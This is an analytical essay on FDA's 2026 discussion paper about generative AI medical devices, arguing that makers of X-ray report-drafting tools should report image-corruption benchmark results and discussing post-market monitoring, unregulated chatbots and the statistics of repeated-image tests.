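### FDA's ideas for generative devices

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments on 26 questions. The paper is the best indication of how FDA might eventually review a tool that drafts reports, although FDA says on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence the agency will expect.

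The proposed approach resembles the way hospitals assess doctors. A device would first be tested on a set of benchmarks. Its developer would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on past cases, or on current ones with its output hidden from the treating doctors. The FDA would expect more evidence if the device acts more independently or if relying on a wrong answer would do more harm.

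Benchmarks would therefore have a formal role, but apparently not benchmarks that corrupt images. Innolitics lists ten groups of skills that the tests would cover. Under robustness, its summary includes repeated runs, paraphrased questions, reordered inputs and long conversations. A report-drafting tool could pass all of these tests and still invent findings when the X-ray is blurred.

Another group of tests, on calibration and uncertainty, could be more relevant. FDA would treat false confidence as a safety failure and would want a device to defer to a clinician when appropriate. Innolitics' examples are contested or outdated medical information, but a developer could also use unreadable images and check whether the device drafts a normal report or flags the scan as unreadable.

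FDA also wants to test the finished product instead of the foundation model alone. This limits what published corruption results can show about a product. A hospital's assistant might use the same model that Cheng and colleagues tested but add a quality check that rejects blurred scans, which would make their results too pessimistic. It might also use software that shrinks the image first, which could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

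FDA separately suggests that the makers of foundation models could give it confidential information for device companies to refer to. This could include known failures in healthcare and benchmark results for different groups of patients. Results from image-corruption benchmarks would fit well in these submissions. But the arrangement would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that model makers have "limited incentive to disclose". Even if model makers took part, doctors and patients wouldn't see the information.

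| Document | Status | Closest it comes to a corruption test |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft guidance on AI devices | Draft recommendations | Robustness to foreseeable input changes, with noise, light and rotation as examples |
| FDA's guidance on decision-support software | Final, not binding | Determines which software is a device |
| FDA's discussion paper on generative AI | For discussion only | Benchmarks for the finished device, including repeated runs and rephrased questions |
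| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Legislation | General duty of resilience |

RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials at a conference in Boston discussed regulatory frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in lighter requirements before sale, but its argument is reasonable.

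In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) is more doubtful that the trade will happen. She notes that FDA guidance already lets evidence collected after sale fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it.

Monitoring could easily miss the effect of poor images. The FDA suggests, among other things, that clinicians review a sample of a device's real outputs. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays are poor, and the assistant makes serious errors in 5% of drafts from good images and 15% of drafts from poor ones. A random sample of 1,000 drafts would include about 20 from poor images, and three of those would contain serious errors. The whole sample would contain 52 errors, too few to stand out from the 50 expected if image quality made no difference.

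If the reviewers instead chose 500 drafts from poor images and 500 from good ones, they would find about 75 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. This would take the same amount of work and make the higher error rate on poor images obvious. To choose drafts this way, the hospital would need a record of image quality that doesn't depend on the assistant's assessment.

Monitoring requirements are also weaker than the discussion suggests. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but FDA says in the 2025 draft that it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route Chest XRay took.

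### Scans shown to general chatbots

The discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, states that FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Whether software is a device depends on the medical purpose for which a company offers it. FDA can review an assistant sold for reading X-rays, even if it contains the same model as a general chatbot. The chatbot generally isn't a device, even if a patient uploads an X-ray to it.

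MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

The public evidence on corrupted medical images is most relevant to the products with the least oversight. Most of the general models in the medical tests described earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude, are the kind people use through chatbots, and none of those tests appears to cover a device that the FDA has authorised.

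Some standard corruptions are also more realistic in images sent to chatbots than in images sent directly from a hospital scanner. A patient may photograph an X-ray on a computer screen, at an angle, with a lamp reflected in the glass, and a messaging app may then compress the picture. Glare, rotation, blur and compression are all realistic in that case. A good chatbot test would use photographs of screens and ask open questions such as "Is this normal?", since patients don't supply a list of possible diagnoses.

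The possible harm also differs, because a radiologist can compare a draft with the original scan and most patients can't. In the discussion paper, FDA gives this reason for possibly treating advice to patients as higher-risk. The agency may therefore ask for more evidence from a company that offers patients a medical assistant, even though patients can still ask a general chatbot whose developer has provided none.

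Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images that nobody uploaded. A patient whose picture failed to upload would need to know that the chatbot had received nothing, so a warning that the chatbot isn't a doctor would help only a little.

### Whether to add corruption tests to submissions

The best argument for adding corruption tests is that poor-quality images showing a particular disease are rare. Suppose a finding appears in one X-ray in 1,000 and, independently, one X-ray in 50 is of poor quality. To collect 50 poor-quality X-rays that show the finding, a company would need to search about 2.5 million images. If it used software to add artifacts to X-rays that show the finding, it would need to search only about 50,000. For a tool that covers 100 findings, this difference could determine whether the company runs the test.

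Corrupting images with software also makes a fair comparison possible. In the draft guidance, FDA stresses the value of comparing a device with an alternative on the same patients, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result. A corruption test similarly compares good and poor images of the same patients. Real poor images often come from sicker patients, as in Zhu and colleagues' study, which makes it hard to separate the effect of image quality from that of illness.

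Tests that are easy to repeat would be especially valuable when the underlying model changes. FDA's discussion paper says the foundation model's maker, rather than the device company, might initiate that change. Testing 200 badly degraded scans would be enough to detect a drop in flagging as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The main objection is that nobody has shown that artifacts added by software predict how medical VLMs perform on real scans of poor quality. FDA's draft guidance already asks companies that submit synthetic data to explain how they created it and why it suits the purpose. A scan with added noise may not meet FDA's definition of synthetic data, but the same explanation would be useful. For motion in an MRI scan, a company might simulate the effect on the scanner's raw measurements instead of blurring the finished image.

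Public benchmarks have further weaknesses as regulatory evidence. Innolitics reports that FDA's discussion paper lists three: models may have seen the questions in training, scores may be too close to the maximum to distinguish products, and the data may not represent real patients. Under the draft guidance, companies should also keep test data away from the people developing the model, which is impossible with images that anyone can download. A better test would use public software to add artifacts to hidden images from several hospitals.

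The number of images can be misleading as well. MediMeta-C has 36 versions of each original image, including the clean one. A test of 200 patients would then contain 7,200 images, but they aren't 7,200 independent cases. A common approximation is

effective number of cases = total images ÷ (1 + (versions per patient − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same image is 0.8, the test provides only as much information as about 248 independent cases. At an average accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 5 points, compared with 0.9 points if every image is treated as independent. In the draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to account for repeated observations of the same patient.

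Corruption tests also leave out the clinician, which is a larger gap. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence the FDA describes is the reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Such a study could show whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes on poor scans, but it takes many hours of their time. If 15 radiologists each read 200 X-rays with and without the software, at three minutes per reading, the study takes 300 hours. Repeating it on images with one kind of artifact takes another 300.

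This is a good reason to use both. A company could run dozens of artifacts through the software and then give radiologists the one or two that cause the most serious errors. It should choose these by counting missed diagnoses and false alarms, including those on images the device didn't flag, rather than by average accuracy. It would also be wise to include one artifact that seemed harmless, in case the software test missed a problem.

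Companies may object that extra tests delay useful products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Delay is a fair concern if regulators require a new reader study for every artifact, but it is a weak objection to running software on images the company has already collected. FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

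Setting a pass mark would be much harder. Lenz points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how companies should define the design requirements that acceptance criteria follow from. A limit of, say, 5 points of lost accuracy would be arbitrary, because the same loss could mean a few missed cases or thousands of false alarms. A fixed limit could also favor a device that performs badly on clean images and so has little accuracy to lose.

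In a separate request for comments, summarised in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA says that tests on past data and static benchmarks don't effectively predict how devices behave in changing real-world conditions. A corruption test is also a static benchmark, even if it covers more conditions than most.

I think FDA should ask makers of image-reading devices to report image-corruption benchmark results, without setting a common pass mark. Reviewers could then ask why a device fails on motion blur, or require a warning on its label. If the results were public, hospitals could use them to compare products. The 2025 draft guidance already mentions noise, light and rotation, so FDA could easily add this request to the final version. It would mainly need to extend that passage from phone apps to scanners and ask what the device does when it can't read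 the image.
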